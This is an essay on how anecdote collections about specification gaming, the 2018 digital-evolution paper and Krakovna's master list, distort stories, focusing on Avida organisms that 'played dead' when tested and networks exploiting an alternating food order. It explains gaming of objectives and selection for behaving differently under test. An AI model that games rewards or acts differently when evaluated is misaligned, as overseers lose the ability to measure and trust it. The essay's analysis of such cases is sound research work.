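# How collections of AI anecdotes pass on unverified stories

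## How the two collections were made

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's answers to get the reward for good homework, instead of learning the material. In artificial intelligence, the term applies when a designer sets a program to maximise some number and the program raises it in a way the designer did not want.

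An invented example shows how this happens. An engineer wants a simulated robot arm to sort letters from a tray into pigeonholes. She scores each attempt out of 100, subtracting a point for every letter still in the tray after a minute. A program generates a few hundred random controllers for the arm, tests them, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats the process with the copies. After several hundred rounds, the best controller gets a perfect 100 by tipping the tray over and emptying the letters onto the floor.

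*Digital evolution* applies variation, copying and selection to programs or simulated creatures in a computer. A *fitness function* automatically scores the candidates, and the scores determine which ones an evolutionary algorithm copies. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) liken this selection to a breeder choosing which horses to mate. They also describe experiments with no explicit fitness function, where digital organisms compete for storage space or processor time and some survive long enough to reproduce.

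Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, can go wrong in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

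Writers on AI safety like such stories, many of which reach them through two collections. These are the 2018 paper by Lehman and colleagues and the "master list", a public spreadsheet of specification gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, opened in April that year. How much a story proves depends on who saw the event and what happened to the account afterwards, and the two collections handled both matters differently.

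### The call for anecdotes

The idea for the paper came out of lab meetings at Michigan State University. In Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution* (2018), a podcast interview with the three lead organizers (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic), Clune recalled that people presenting their research there would regularly mention something funny that had happened while they were setting up an experiment. After one especially good story, Elizabeth Ostrowski, a member of the lab, said that they should try to write these down. According to the paper's acknowledgements, she suggested this more than a decade earlier. Some of the events were older still. Karl Sims published his virtual creatures in 1994, and a story about a tic-tac-toe program comes from a 1997 university class.

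The organizers put out an open call and made everyone whose material was included a co-author, a method Tim Taylor had piloted on an earlier paper. They sent the call to digital evolution mailing lists. According to Clune, anyone whose lab had seen evolution (or any other kind of optimization) do something hilarious could send in a description and join the paper. They received about 90 submissions. The first preprint version contained 27 anecdotes and the fourth contained 32. Lehman, Clune and colleagues kept the 32 in the version of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* published in *Artificial Life* in 2020, where they add that all co-authors of each selected submission became co-authors of the article.

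These numbers don't give an acceptance rate, because the organizers seem to count by heading, and a single heading can hold several stories. One heading covers stories from three different teams: an evolved lens more than 20 metres thick, a cluster of carbon atoms all at the same point, and an impossible map of underground rock. Still, the organizers left out much of what people sent in, and they describe what remained as a "greatest hits" collection. That phrase suggests they chose stories partly for surprise and charm. They may also have considered how well someone could document each story, but they don't say so.

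The organizers were also interested in more than specification gaming. They sorted the anecdotes into four groups: "selection gone wild" (called "misspecified fitness functions" in later versions), where the experimenter asked for the wrong thing; "unintended debugging", where evolution exposed a bug in the software or hardware; results that exceeded expectations; and results that resembled biology. A safety researcher looking for cautionary tales would mostly want the first two groups. The organizers saw all four as evidence of creativity, and they were partly trying to persuade biologists that digital organisms deserve attention.

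### "First-hand" and "fact-checked"

Lehman and colleagues say in their abstract that researchers in the field "have provided first-hand accounts" and that the paper "thus serves as a written, fact-checked collection". The journal version has the same wording.

The word "thus" seems to mean that the checking follows from the accounts being first-hand. Where the authors describe how they compiled the archive, they mention the call for submissions, the choice among submissions and (in the journal) the rule for authorship, but no step at which anybody compared a submission with logs, old code or the memory of a second witness. In the discussion section of an early version, they give as one motive the wish to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists", which again sounds like validation by going to the original scientists.

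Clune's remarks to Software Engineering Daily fit that reading. It bothered him that researchers swapped these stories over beers at conferences and nobody checked them. He said that "sometimes you don't know if the fish has gotten a lot bigger". His remedy was to get each story from the person it had happened to. This removes the errors added in retelling, but it can't do much about whatever the witness has forgotten or tidied up in the twenty years since.

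Co-authorship probably gives researchers reasons both to get the details right and to make their stories more appealing. They sign their names to a story alongside dozens of colleagues, but they get the publication only if the story is good enough to be included. The edited paper also relates the anecdotes in the third person and largely in one voice, so a reader can't tell which sentences are the witness's own.

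Stories labelled "fact-checked" vary a lot in how far an outsider can check them. The 2018 paper links to videos of Sims's creatures and of some jumping creatures that Peter Krcah bred later. For many other stories it cites an earlier publication, and a few are documented only in the paper itself. This does not make the stories doubtful as a class. A first-hand account, from someone who ran or witnessed the experiment, is much better evidence than a rumour but weaker than a record from the time. A reader who sees "fact-checked" could easily mistake a first-hand account for such a record.

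The interview also contains a small example of what the organizers were worried about. In the paper, the tic-tac-toe story is about a five-in-a-row game on an infinitely large board, where an evolved player made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. When Clune told the story aloud about three months after the first preprint, he called the game connect four, even though he was one of the three people who had organized the written version. The slip is harmless in live conversation, and he described the mechanism correctly.

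### Why such stories rarely reach journals

In the fourth version of their paper, Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why such stories are often left out of papers. First, surprise is subjective, and many scientists think subjectivity has no place in a paper. Second, the odd behaviour usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way. Third, by convention authors report the final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often enforce this. In the interview, Misevic described how something goes wrong in month five of a two-year project, the team fixes it, and by the time they write the paper it is no longer interesting "in a classical academic sense".

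This seems right, and it makes stories harder to check. If researchers routinely omit such incidents, we would expect a published paper on the experiment to leave the incident out whether the story is true or invented, so the omission is little evidence either way. Fixing the fault can make checking even harder, because a team that patches the simulator or rewrites the fitness function may not keep the faulty version.

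There are more exceptions than the authors sometimes acknowledge. In the fourth version they write that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature", but their own introduction cites several published cases. One is a 1999 conference paper by Marc Schoenauer and others, openly titled "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers". Incidents seem more likely to be published when they lead to a finding, as Misevic's favourite story did. His team made cooperation more disadvantageous for some digital organisms and expected it to vanish. In some populations it persisted, because the genes for it overlapped with genes that the organisms could not do without. The team published both the failed expectation and the explanation.

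### The master list

Krakovna merged lists that other people had already made, rather than asking witnesses for stories as the paper's organizers had. When she announced her spreadsheet in April 2018, it had 30 examples from collections by the essayist Gwern Branwen, the machine-learning researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, Lehman and colleagues, and others. She also put up a form where anyone could submit more, and it had brought in 20 further examples by the time she looked back on the project.

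She said that creating and maintaining the list had taken her only about ten hours in all. She credited the hard part, finding and summarizing the examples, to the makers of the earlier lists and the people who used the form. She herself put the examples into a common format, clarified or shortened some of the summaries, and decided whether each example fitted the definition of specification gaming or was merely a surprising behaviour or solution.

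Ten hours over fifty examples is twelve minutes each, including the time spent building the spreadsheet. That is enough time to judge whether a summary describes gaming, but hardly enough to read the paper behind it, let alone write to its authors. Her description of the method includes neither step. Her screening could therefore show that a story was the right kind without establishing that it happened.

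Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from those the designer would not have wanted to those the designer would. The flipped Lego block is at one end. At the other is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Anyone screening entries at this pace has to rely on the summary for what the designer wanted, and will misjudge the entry if the summary is wrong about that.

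Krakovna wanted the list to support an argument that depends on the number of examples, so a few bad entries would not spoil it. People who hear a single example tend to reply that one could simply close that loophole. When they see fifty, they can more easily see that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. Bad entries become a problem when someone bases a claim on a single example, and people did use the list that way. One early user valued it as a source of examples to use in conversation that were known to have "actually happened", each with an original source to hand.

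By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples. A text copy of the spreadsheet in a public code repository, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 rows, and their newest source dates from 2021. So the list doubled in its first two years and then barely grew before somebody made the copy. The live spreadsheet may have gained rows since.

### What is in a row

Each row has eight columns. Here is how they look for Sims's creatures, which he bred for speed.

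| Column | Entry for the falling creatures |
|---|---|
| Title | Evolved creatures - falling |
| Description | One sentence: the creatures grow really tall and reach high velocities by falling over |
| Video / Image | Link to a video |
| Authors | Sims, 1994 |
| Original source | Evolved Virtual Creatures |
| Original source link | Link to Sims's paper |
| Source / Credit | Lehman et al, 2018 / Janelle Shane |
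| Source link | Link to the 2018 paper |

The "original source" is the document closest to the event that the list-makers could point to. The credit is for whoever passed the story on, in this case the 2018 paper and Janelle Shane, who writes about AI for a general audience. Together the two entries give part of the story's provenance, the chain of documents and people that links it to the event. The row contains three names but only one witness, Sims, who bred the creatures and also co-authored the 2018 paper. Readers can easily mistake the three names for independent evidence.

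(The row also has a small copying error. Sims's 1994 paper appears in the bibliography of Lehman and colleagues as "Evolving virtual creatures". The spreadsheet has "Evolved", in all three rows that cite it.)

The two collections overlap. Of the 62 rows in the copy, twelve credit the 2018 paper. Two more, about the carbon atoms and the tic-tac-toe program, list that paper as the original source but leave the credit blank. Finding the same story in both collections is therefore not independent confirmation of it.

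The label "original" also doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. Many of the original sources are research papers, but the one for a robot arm that moved a table instead of the block on it is an issue report on a code-sharing site. The source for a Go program that learned to pass forever is a set of slides from a talk, and the source for simulated creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves is a game developer's blog. These may all be good evidence, and a programmer's own bug report, written the same week, can be better evidence than a polished paper. But the format presents them all the same way. It has no column for whether anyone opened the source or whether the incident is in it. Given how researchers write papers, an "original source" could well be a paper about the right experiment that doesn't mention the story. There is no column for doubts either, although one row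 has a reservation in brackets at the end of the description.

### False, unverified, badly summarized

Go back to the letter tray, and suppose that the story has found its way into a list.

The story is *false* if no controller ever tipped a tray. A lecturer may have said "imagine an arm that…" and a listener later remembered it as an event. Calling the story false requires evidence that it didn't happen, such as a complete log of the runs or a denial from the engineer, not just a failure to find the original.

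The story is *unverified* if the engineer remembers the tray but overwrote the code when she fixed the score, and nobody else was watching. It may be true in every detail. The honest course is to present it as her recollection so that readers can weigh it accordingly.

If she has the recording, the story is true but *badly summarized*. The recording shows the arm tipping the tray in two runs out of fifty, in simulation, but in the list this has become a robot in a sorting office that learned to throw the post on the floor. In that case the event is not in doubt, but somebody has dropped the caveats, and anyone who opens the recording can put them back.

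A story can have more than one of these faults, and a bad summary can do more damage than it seems to. The host of Software Engineering Daily gave one such summary while interviewing the organizers. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims scored his creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They grew tall and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep up their speed. The host described a creature whose task was to learn to somersault, and which grew very tall and fell over instead of jumping. He may have blended it with Krcah's creatures, which share a heading with Sims's in the paper; their task was to jump, and they somersaulted. Misevic answered the general question that followed and did not correct the description. The host was right about the tall body, the fall and the somersault, but he gave the wrong goal, which makes it unclear that anything went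 wrong. A creature that has to somersault, and does so by falling over, has arguably done what its designer asked.

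## The digital organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, then director of the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, once tried to stop a population of digital organisms from getting faster at copying themselves. He tested every mutant and deleted those that had sped up. The population sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever he tested them.

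Both collections include the story, which was in print long before either existed. Ofria told it to a magazine writer thirteen years before the 2018 paper, so we can compare two accounts that go back to the same witness and see how other people used each one.

### How an organism gets ahead in Avida

Ofria's organisms lived in Avida, a program that he, Titus Brown and the physicist Chris Adami began building in 1993. In *Avida*, a guide to the software, Ofria and Wilke describe each organism as a small program running on its own virtual processor. Its genome is a list of instructions, usually 50 to 1,000. To reproduce, the organism must copy that list one instruction at a time. Mutations arise when the copying command occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the right one. The world holds a fixed number of organisms, so a new organism typically overwrites another, and genomes that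 copy themselves faster therefore fill more of the space.

An organism can speed up by doing *tasks*. Avida supplies it with numbers, and if it outputs the correct result of certain logical operations on them, it and its offspring get more processor time. The standard setup rewards nine such operations. Avida checks only whether the output is right for the inputs, not how the organism computed it. The instructions include comparisons, such as whether two stored numbers are equal, so what an organism does next can depend on which numbers it has just read.

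Researchers can also run an organism alone, outside the population, in a *test environment* to measure how fast it replicates. Avida runs it until it produces a viable offspring or reaches a time limit. If it reaches the limit first, Avida counts it as dead. The limit is necessary because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever replicate, which is a version of the halting problem in computer science.

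### Speed and robustness

At high mutation rates, the organism that copies itself fastest doesn't always win. In a hypothetical example, organism A makes ten offspring in the time that organism B makes six, but mutations break A's program more often than B's. If two of A's offspring still work and five of B's do, B's descendants will take over because B, though slower, is more *robust* to mutation.

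Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) found this effect in Avida, in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, one in each pair at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant genome from the low-mutation population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. When the team made the two genomes compete at a range of mutation rates, the advantage switched to the slower one in all 12 cases as the rate went up. In a Caltech press release, Wilke said that organisms "can trade replication speed for robustness against mutations".

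According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria found the organisms that played dead while studying robustness to mutation. An organism may do well at a high mutation rate because it is robust, or because it performs tasks that let it copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness separately from the effect of the tasks, so he needed replication rates to stop improving.

### The filter and what got through it

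Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and run the new mutant alone in a test environment, to see how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that beat its parent's speed and left the others in the population.

This filter removed only mutants that were faster than their parents. It let through slower ones, and ones that seemed unable to replicate at all. That was reasonable, because robustness is protection against harmful mutations, so an experiment on robustness has to allow them. But it also meant that an organism could pass the filter by appearing unable to replicate.

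Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. After what Lehman and colleagues call "surprise and confusion", Ofria noticed that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they recognized those numbers. In the population, where the inputs were different, they kept replicating faster and faster.

A program a few hundred instructions long can "recognize" a test with no more than a comparison in the right place, and it doesn't need to know that there is a test. The 2018 paper doesn't give the sequence of mutations, but this is one way it could have gone. First, a mutation happens to break the copying routine whenever a particular number comes in. That number hardly ever turns up in the population, so the defect does almost no harm there. It turns up every time in the test, so the mutant looks dead and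 the filter doesn't remove it. Later, one of its descendants picks up a mutation that lets it do a task, which makes it faster in the population, but it still looks dead in the test.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms received outside the tests. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now did the rewarded tasks only some of the time. If an organism didn't do a task during its test, it appeared to replicate no faster than its parent and was returned to the population, where it would do the task at other times and benefit. Lehman and colleagues say that the organisms "made use of randomness" but don't say where the randomness came from. It could have come from the random inputs. For example, an organism that does a task only when the first number is odd is in effect doing it at random.

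Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each organism's line of descent while the population was running, and eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms no longer gained anything by behaving differently in a test, because he was now measuring the speed he cared about.

### Why half the time?

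Lehman and colleagues illustrate the second strategy with an organism that does a task half of the time. A toy model shows why one half is a natural choice.

Suppose an organism does a task with probability *p* on any occasion, including the test. The filter deletes it if it does the task in the test, so it survives with probability 1 − *p*. If it survives, it collects the reward a fraction *p* of the time, so its expected benefit is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

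| How often it does the task (*p*) | Chance of passing the test (1 − *p*) | Expected benefit, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An organism that never does the task always passes and gains nothing, while one that always does it never survives to gain anything. The best value is in the middle. (In algebra, *p*(1 − *p*) equals ¼ − (*p* − ½)², which is largest when *p* is one half.)

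The model leaves out a lot that affects the exact peak. A deleted organism loses all its offspring, including those it would have had without doing any task. Suppose an organism leaves 1 descendant if it never does the task and 1 + *b* if it always does. It then does best at the value of *p* that maximizes (1 − *p*)(1 + *bp*). If the task doubles the number of descendants (*b* = 1), this expression equals 1 − *p*², and the organism does best by never doing the task. If the task quadruples the number (*b* = 3), the best value of *p* is one third. But Ofria's system ran the test only when a mutation occurred, so perfect copies of an organism that survived by luck escaped testing, which favours organisms that do the task more often.

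Retellings shouldn't present the figure of one half as a finding, because Lehman and colleagues introduce it with "for example" and don't report what frequencies the organisms evolved.

### The 2005 account

Zimmer (2005) told the story near the end of "Testing Darwin", a long article about Avida for the science magazine *Discover*. It was the cover story in February of that year, as The Panda's Thumb's *Avida in Discover Magazine* (2005) noted at the time. (The copy on Carl Zimmer's own website is dated 19 May.)

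The core of the story was already in place in this 2005 version. Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped digital organisms from adapting, so he tested every mutant and killed it if the mutation was beneficial. The organisms kept getting faster anyway. He eventually realized that they could detect the test from the numbers he fed them, and so avoid being killed.

The match between the two accounts is some evidence for the story, because a tale that Ofria had embroidered for the 2018 call would probably differ from what he had told a journalist thirteen years earlier. The story was also in print while several people who later co-wrote the 2018 paper were working on Avida. Zimmer interviewed Adami, Richard Lenski, Robert Pennock and Dusan Misevic (later one of the three organizers) for the same article. They would have been well placed to object if the story was wrong, but none of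 them vouches for it separately, so both accounts still rest on Ofria's word.

One difference between the accounts is what the organisms stop doing in the test. Zimmer writes that they stop processing numbers, whereas in the 2018 paper they stop replicating. Either would get them past the filter, because an organism that skips its tasks looks no faster than its parent, and one that stops replicating looks dead. But only an organism that stops replicating is strictly playing dead. Perhaps Zimmer simplified, or perhaps different lineages did different things; we can't tell from the two texts.

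The endings differ too. In 2005 Ofria told Zimmer, "I can't get them to stop adapting," but in the 2018 account he has a fix that works. He may have found it in between, or he may have already had it in 2005 and left it out because it would have made the quote less striking.

The story included talk of trickery from the start, and some of it came from Ofria, the witness. Zimmer writes that the organisms "had tricked him", and Ofria explains their behaviour as if they had spoken: "they said, 'Let's play dead.'" The later account, in the 2018 paper, is more careful. It describes the organisms as "in effect" playing dead when faced with "what amounted to a predator".

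### What readers of the magazine made of it

Two retellings from 2005 show how quickly details were lost. *Testing Darwin* (2005), a blog summary that borrowed the article's title, kept the essential rule that Ofria killed organisms with beneficial mutations, and the detail about not processing numbers. But it described the organisms as defying "Ofria's best attempts to control their evolution". Zimmer describes one scheme and reports no other attempt by that point.

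The second version is shorter. In *Digital Life and Evolution*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, mrivorey wrote that the digital life forms "avoided scientists attempts at 'killing' them, by playing dead". This leaves out the test and the fact that Ofria killed only the mutants that had improved. Somebody who knew only this sentence would picture scientists trying to wipe out the whole population, and the organisms lying low until the scientists had gone away. That is close to the opposite of the experiment, in which Ofria did not kill organisms that stayed the same.

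Commenters on the post also treated the organisms as AI. One headed a comment "Here comes SKYNET", after the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Another, under the heading "AI getting out of control", proposed a constitutional amendment limiting combat robots in the American military. They were reacting to the post as a whole, and the first was plainly joking, but it took only one link and one comment thread for the story to change from a few hundred instructions in a virtual world to an AI that might take over the army.

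### The paper named as the source

The master list includes the story under the title "Playing dumb". The 2024 copy, known as *Specification Gaming Examples*, cites the 2001 paper by Wilke and colleagues as the original source. It credits the 2018 paper and Luke Muehlhauser, who writes about risks from AI.

The link to the original source leads to the experiment with the 40 pairs of populations. The abstract mentions neither organisms that played dead nor a filter against faster mutants. Ofria and Wilke later summarized the paper at some length in their guide to Avida, and their summary doesn't mention the episode either. The 2001 experiment compared fast copiers with slow ones, and a rule that deleted every mutant faster than its parent would have made it harder to evolve the fast ones. Somebody would have to go through the full text and the supplement (a short document and two movies) to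 rule the episode out completely, but the experiment's design gives no reason to expect it.

The paper most likely ended up in the row through a footnote. Lehman and colleagues give only one reference in their passage about Ofria, and they attach it to the opening words about "high-mutation-rate environments", as background on his field of research. Someone filling in the "original source" column would naturally use the only reference in the passage, which would explain why the spreadsheet cites a background paper as the source for the event.

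The incident may well have happened after the paper was finished. *Nature* received the manuscript in December 2000, whereas Zimmer, writing for an issue of early 2005, says that Ofria ran his experiment "not long ago". Journalists use that phrase loosely, so it is weak evidence by itself. But in a chapter that cites work from 2004, Ofria and Wilke mention a "current" experiment in which they reverted all neutral mutations and left the helpful and harmful ones alone, which is similar to deleting all the helpful ones. This suggests that the Avida researchers were interfering with one class of mutation at a time in about 2004, some years after they had finished the paper.

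Zimmer's article would have been a much better entry for the column. It describes the incident and quotes the man who ran the experiment.

### What changed in the row

The description in "Playing dumb" is one of the longest in the spreadsheet, and most of it is accurate, including the pause after each mutation, the isolated test, the comparison with the parent, the randomized inputs and the probabilistic strategy. It differs from the original account at the beginning and the end.

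| | Zimmer | Lehman and colleagues | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why he did it | To see what happened if he stopped adaptation | To separate the benefit of tasks from robustness to mutation | To limit the replication rate of a digital organism |
| What the organisms did in the test | Stopped processing numbers | Stopped replicating | "Play dead" |
| After he randomized the inputs | Not in the story | They did tasks some of the time | They did tasks some of the time |
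| How it ended | He could not stop them adapting | He found a fix by tracking lineages | They kept speeding up |

In the row, the researcher "wanted to limit the replication rate of a digital organism". He wanted this only to hold one variable constant while he measured another. Because the row leaves out the research question, the limit looks like the goal, and the experiment looks like an attempt at containment.

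The ending pushes the same way. The row stops with the organisms slipping through the test and speeding up from then on. Lehman and colleagues go straight on from there to the lineage fix. Space can't have been the problem, since one more short sentence would have covered it. Leaving it out changes the lesson a reader takes away. In the 2018 paper, a bad measurement failed twice and a better one succeeded. In the row, the researcher tries twice, the organisms beat him twice, and that is all. (As it happens, this brings the row closer to what Ofria told Zimmer, but the row credits the 2018 paper, which has the fix.)

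The row also attributes a motive to the organisms, which play dead "so they would not be eliminated". Biologists often talk like this. They say that a moth is brown so that birds won't see it, when they mean that birds ate the moths that were easier to see. Readers of the 2018 paper, many of them biologists, would understand the phrase this way without noticing. But many readers of a list about AI safety are interested in whether a system might work out that someone is testing it and decide to hide something, and they could take the phrase as a report of that happening.

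Only two substitutions would turn this into a much more alarming story. The first is to replace "digital organisms" with "AI". This is defensible, because evolutionary algorithms have long counted as a branch of artificial intelligence, but most people now take "AI" to mean a single trained system that holds conversations or takes actions. Avida organisms are short programs, and their behaviour changed over many generations. Each organism either had the mutation or lacked it, so no individual organism learned to deceive anyone.

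The second substitution, "safety test" for the filter, is wrong. Ofria deleted the fast replicators because they would have spoiled his data, not because he was afraid of them. Zimmer reports Lenski's view that Avida works as its own quarantine, since the organisms can exist only in its computer language. "Safety test" implies that somebody had judged the organisms dangerous and that the danger got out, and neither happened. But someone who had read only the row, which describes a researcher trying and failing to limit replication, could make that substitution in good faith.

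### Selection for passing a test

Even with the research question and the fix restored, the story illustrates a problem that safety researchers have good reason to care about. If you keep candidates based on how they do on a test, you select for doing well on the test. Whether you also select for the trait the test was meant to measure depends on how closely the two are correlated, and where they differ, selection will favor candidates that do well on the test without having the trait.

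The two failures had different causes. With constant inputs, the test differed from ordinary life in a way that an organism could detect. Randomizing the inputs removed that cue, but the test was also short. It judged a mutant on a small sample of its behaviour, so a mutant that behaved inconsistently could pass by luck. An organism in the second phase could therefore benefit from doing its tasks only some of the time, even if it couldn't tell the test from ordinary life.

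The mechanism is also plausible, given what else happened in Avida. Ofria and Wilke warn that the organisms will exploit any mistake in an experiment. For example, the inputs were originally only 16 bits long, and the organisms soon evolved to guess at random, which often took less time than doing the computation. The team switched to 32 bits, which raised the number of possible values from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. Ofria and Wilke add that not all such "cheating" will be as easy to find. Playing dead would have been an excellent second example, so its absence is one more small sign that it hadn't happened yet when they wrote the passage.

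I think the most serious objection is that neither account gives the number of runs or how often the behaviour appeared. Zimmer mentions that, until shortly before he wrote, a typical Avida experiment ended with a single dominant type of organism. One lucky lineage could therefore have evolved the behaviour once and then replaced all the others. Ofria would have seen just what he describes, even though "The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs" sounds as if the whole population made the discovery. If that happened, the story shows that selection *can* produce test-dependent behaviour, but it is very weak evidence of how readily it does.

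Unlike most stories of this kind, this one could be tested. The Avida team gave the software away free, and Ofria and Wilke estimated that a desktop computer of the time could run 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day. Anyone could rebuild the filter with constant inputs, run it a hundred times, and count how many populations end up playing dead, then repeat the runs with random inputs to see how often the organisms actually do their tasks. The results wouldn't prove that this happened to Ofria, but they would supply the frequencies missing from both of his accounts.

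## The networks that ignored the food

The master list left out the purpose and ending of Ofria's story, and it added false details to the story just before his in the 2018 paper. Its row "Data order - mushrooms" describes neural networks that were evolved to "classify edible and poisonous mushrooms" but failed to learn anything about the "input images". The actual experiment had no input images, and its networks weren't classifying mushrooms.

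### Summer food and winter food

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and it learns by changing those strengths. When it learns a second task, it often overwrites the connections it needed for the first, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) asked whether networks would forget less if they were *modular*, or made up of clusters with few connections between them. Learning could then change one cluster without changing the others.

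The experiment used a simulated world with two seasons. Each season has its own four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, and a network meets every item once a day. Five days of summer are followed by five days of winter, and then the summer items return, with the same two poisonous. A lifetime is three such years, or 120 meetings with an item. A network that remembers last summer does well on the first day of the new one, while one that has forgotten must eat the poison again to relearn which items to avoid. The program picks the poisonous items at random for each lifetime, so networks can't inherit the answers through evolution.

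The network has ten inputs and one output. Eight of the inputs stand for the eight items, and only the input for the item in front of the network is on. The other two are a reward signal, which comes on when the network eats something nutritious, and a punishment signal for poison. An output above zero counts as eating. Ellefsen and colleagues explain that they were modelling a middle stage of thought, after vision and object recognition but before the animal has decided what to do. The network therefore doesn't have to identify the items itself.

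Fitness depended on the number of nutritious items eaten minus the number of poisonous ones. On the scale the team used to report performance, a network that eats everything gets 0.5, as does one that eats nothing, and a perfect network gets 1. They ran evolution 100 times with a penalty for each connection and 100 times without. The penalty made the networks more modular and raised the median score from 0.78 to 0.94. When the team wiped what the networks had learned at the end of each season, both groups scored 0.91, which suggests that the penalty had helped mainly by improving memory from one season to the next. (Researchers who returned to the problem in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* (2017) point out that the modular networks forgot less but did not develop a separate module for each task.)

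### Eat, ignore, eat, ignore

According to the 2018 paper by Lehman and colleagues, the program in this experiment originally presented food and poison in strict alternation. The team found high-scoring networks that had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input. These networks were reversing their most recent reward, which worked because poison always followed food and food always followed poison. The team solved the problem by randomizing the order.

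Lehman and colleagues don't describe the wiring, but a simple rule would be enough: eat each item unless the previous one produced a reward. An ignored item produces no reward, so the network always eats the one after it. Here is how the rule performs on eight items in alternating order and on eight in one possible random order.

| Item | Alternating order | Response | Random order | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
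| 1 | Food | Eats (right) | Poison | Eats (wrong) |
| 2 | Poison | Ignores (right) | Food | Eats (right) |
| 3 | Food | Eats (right) | Food | Ignores (wrong) |
| 4 | Poison | Ignores (right) | Poison | Eats (wrong) |
| 5 | Food | Eats (right) | Food | Eats (right) |
| 6 | Poison | Ignores (right) | Poison | Ignores (right) |
| 7 | Food | Eats (right) | Poison | Eats (wrong) |
| 8 | Poison | Ignores (right) | Food | Eats (right) |
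| Score | | 100% | | 50% |

If the alternating sequence starts with poison, the network gets the first item wrong and the rest right. In a random order, the score varies from one sequence to the next. If a coin toss decides each item, the average is exactly 50%, because earlier items carry no information about the next one.

Each day in the published experiment has exactly two foods and two poisons, so the order is not quite a series of coin tosses. If the first item is a food, two of the three left are poisons, so guessing that the next item will be of the other kind gives a slight advantage. Averaged over the six possible orders of a day, the rule in the table gets 13 answers right out of 24, or 54%. A network that kept a perfect count of the day's foods and poisons but ignored the current item could average at most 17 out of 24, or 71%. Both published medians are higher than that, so the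 typical networks in the final experiment must have used the identity of the items.

The experiment could not have answered its question with the alternation in place. A network that follows the alternation rule stores nothing about any item, so it has nothing to forget and the change of season doesn't affect it. It would look like a network with a perfect memory. The penalty on connections would probably have made this worse by favouring a solution that needs hardly any connections.

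Ellefsen and colleagues did report a related problem. Some of their networks never learned anything, and a measure of forgetting scored them as perfect because they had nothing to forget. The team therefore compared forgetting in only the 50 best runs from each group. Readers needed to know about this problem because it affected the final analysis. The alternation no longer affected anything by the time the team wrote the paper, and they left it out.

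The story is fairly good evidence. All three members of the team are co-authors of the 2018 paper, so the account comes from the people who ran the experiment. It doesn't include the number of runs in which the shortcut appeared. But Ellefsen and colleagues put their exact source code and settings in Dryad, a public archive, so a programmer could find out by restoring the alternating order and running the code again.

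### Which document has the mushrooms?

The master list gives the 2015 paper as the original source and credits the 2018 paper. Unlike the citation for Ofria's organisms, this one leads to the right experiment, but Ellefsen and colleagues don't mention the fault in the 2015 paper. They come closest when they explain that they shuffle the items because meeting them in a different order "may affect learning". The paper describes the experiment after the repair, with the items in a new random order every day, so somebody who checked the row against its source might well conclude that the story was false.

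The text of the 2015 paper doesn't mention mushrooms either. Two of its diagrams depict food items for the reader, but the network received one signal per item, not a picture. Lehman and colleagues mention mushrooms twice. First they illustrate the rewards with "apple = edible, mushroom = poisonous", where the mushroom is an example of a poison and the food is an apple. Then they compare the networks to a blind person who can identify poisonous mushrooms by colour.

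| | Ellefsen and colleagues | Lehman and colleagues | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn which items to eat | Learn which items to eat | Classify mushrooms |
| Input | One signal per item, plus reward and punishment | "Sensory input" | Images |
| Mushrooms | None in the text | One example and one simile | The whole subject |
| Order of items | Random | Alternating, later random | Alternating |
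| Shortcut | Not mentioned | Reverse the last reward | Use the alternating order |

Whoever wrote the row seems to have mistaken the example and the simile for a description of the task. The images probably come from the simile too, since it is about someone who can't see. Lehman and colleagues meant the simile as a joke about how little the networks needed to know, but someone skimming for a one-sentence summary could easily think a network was supposed to look at mushrooms and didn't.

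The row's writer may also have found a mushroom classifier plausible because they knew of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a data set of 8,124 samples for sorting mushrooms into edible and poisonous. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the images, since the data set describes each mushroom by 22 categorical features and contains no pictures.

### Retellings in 2018

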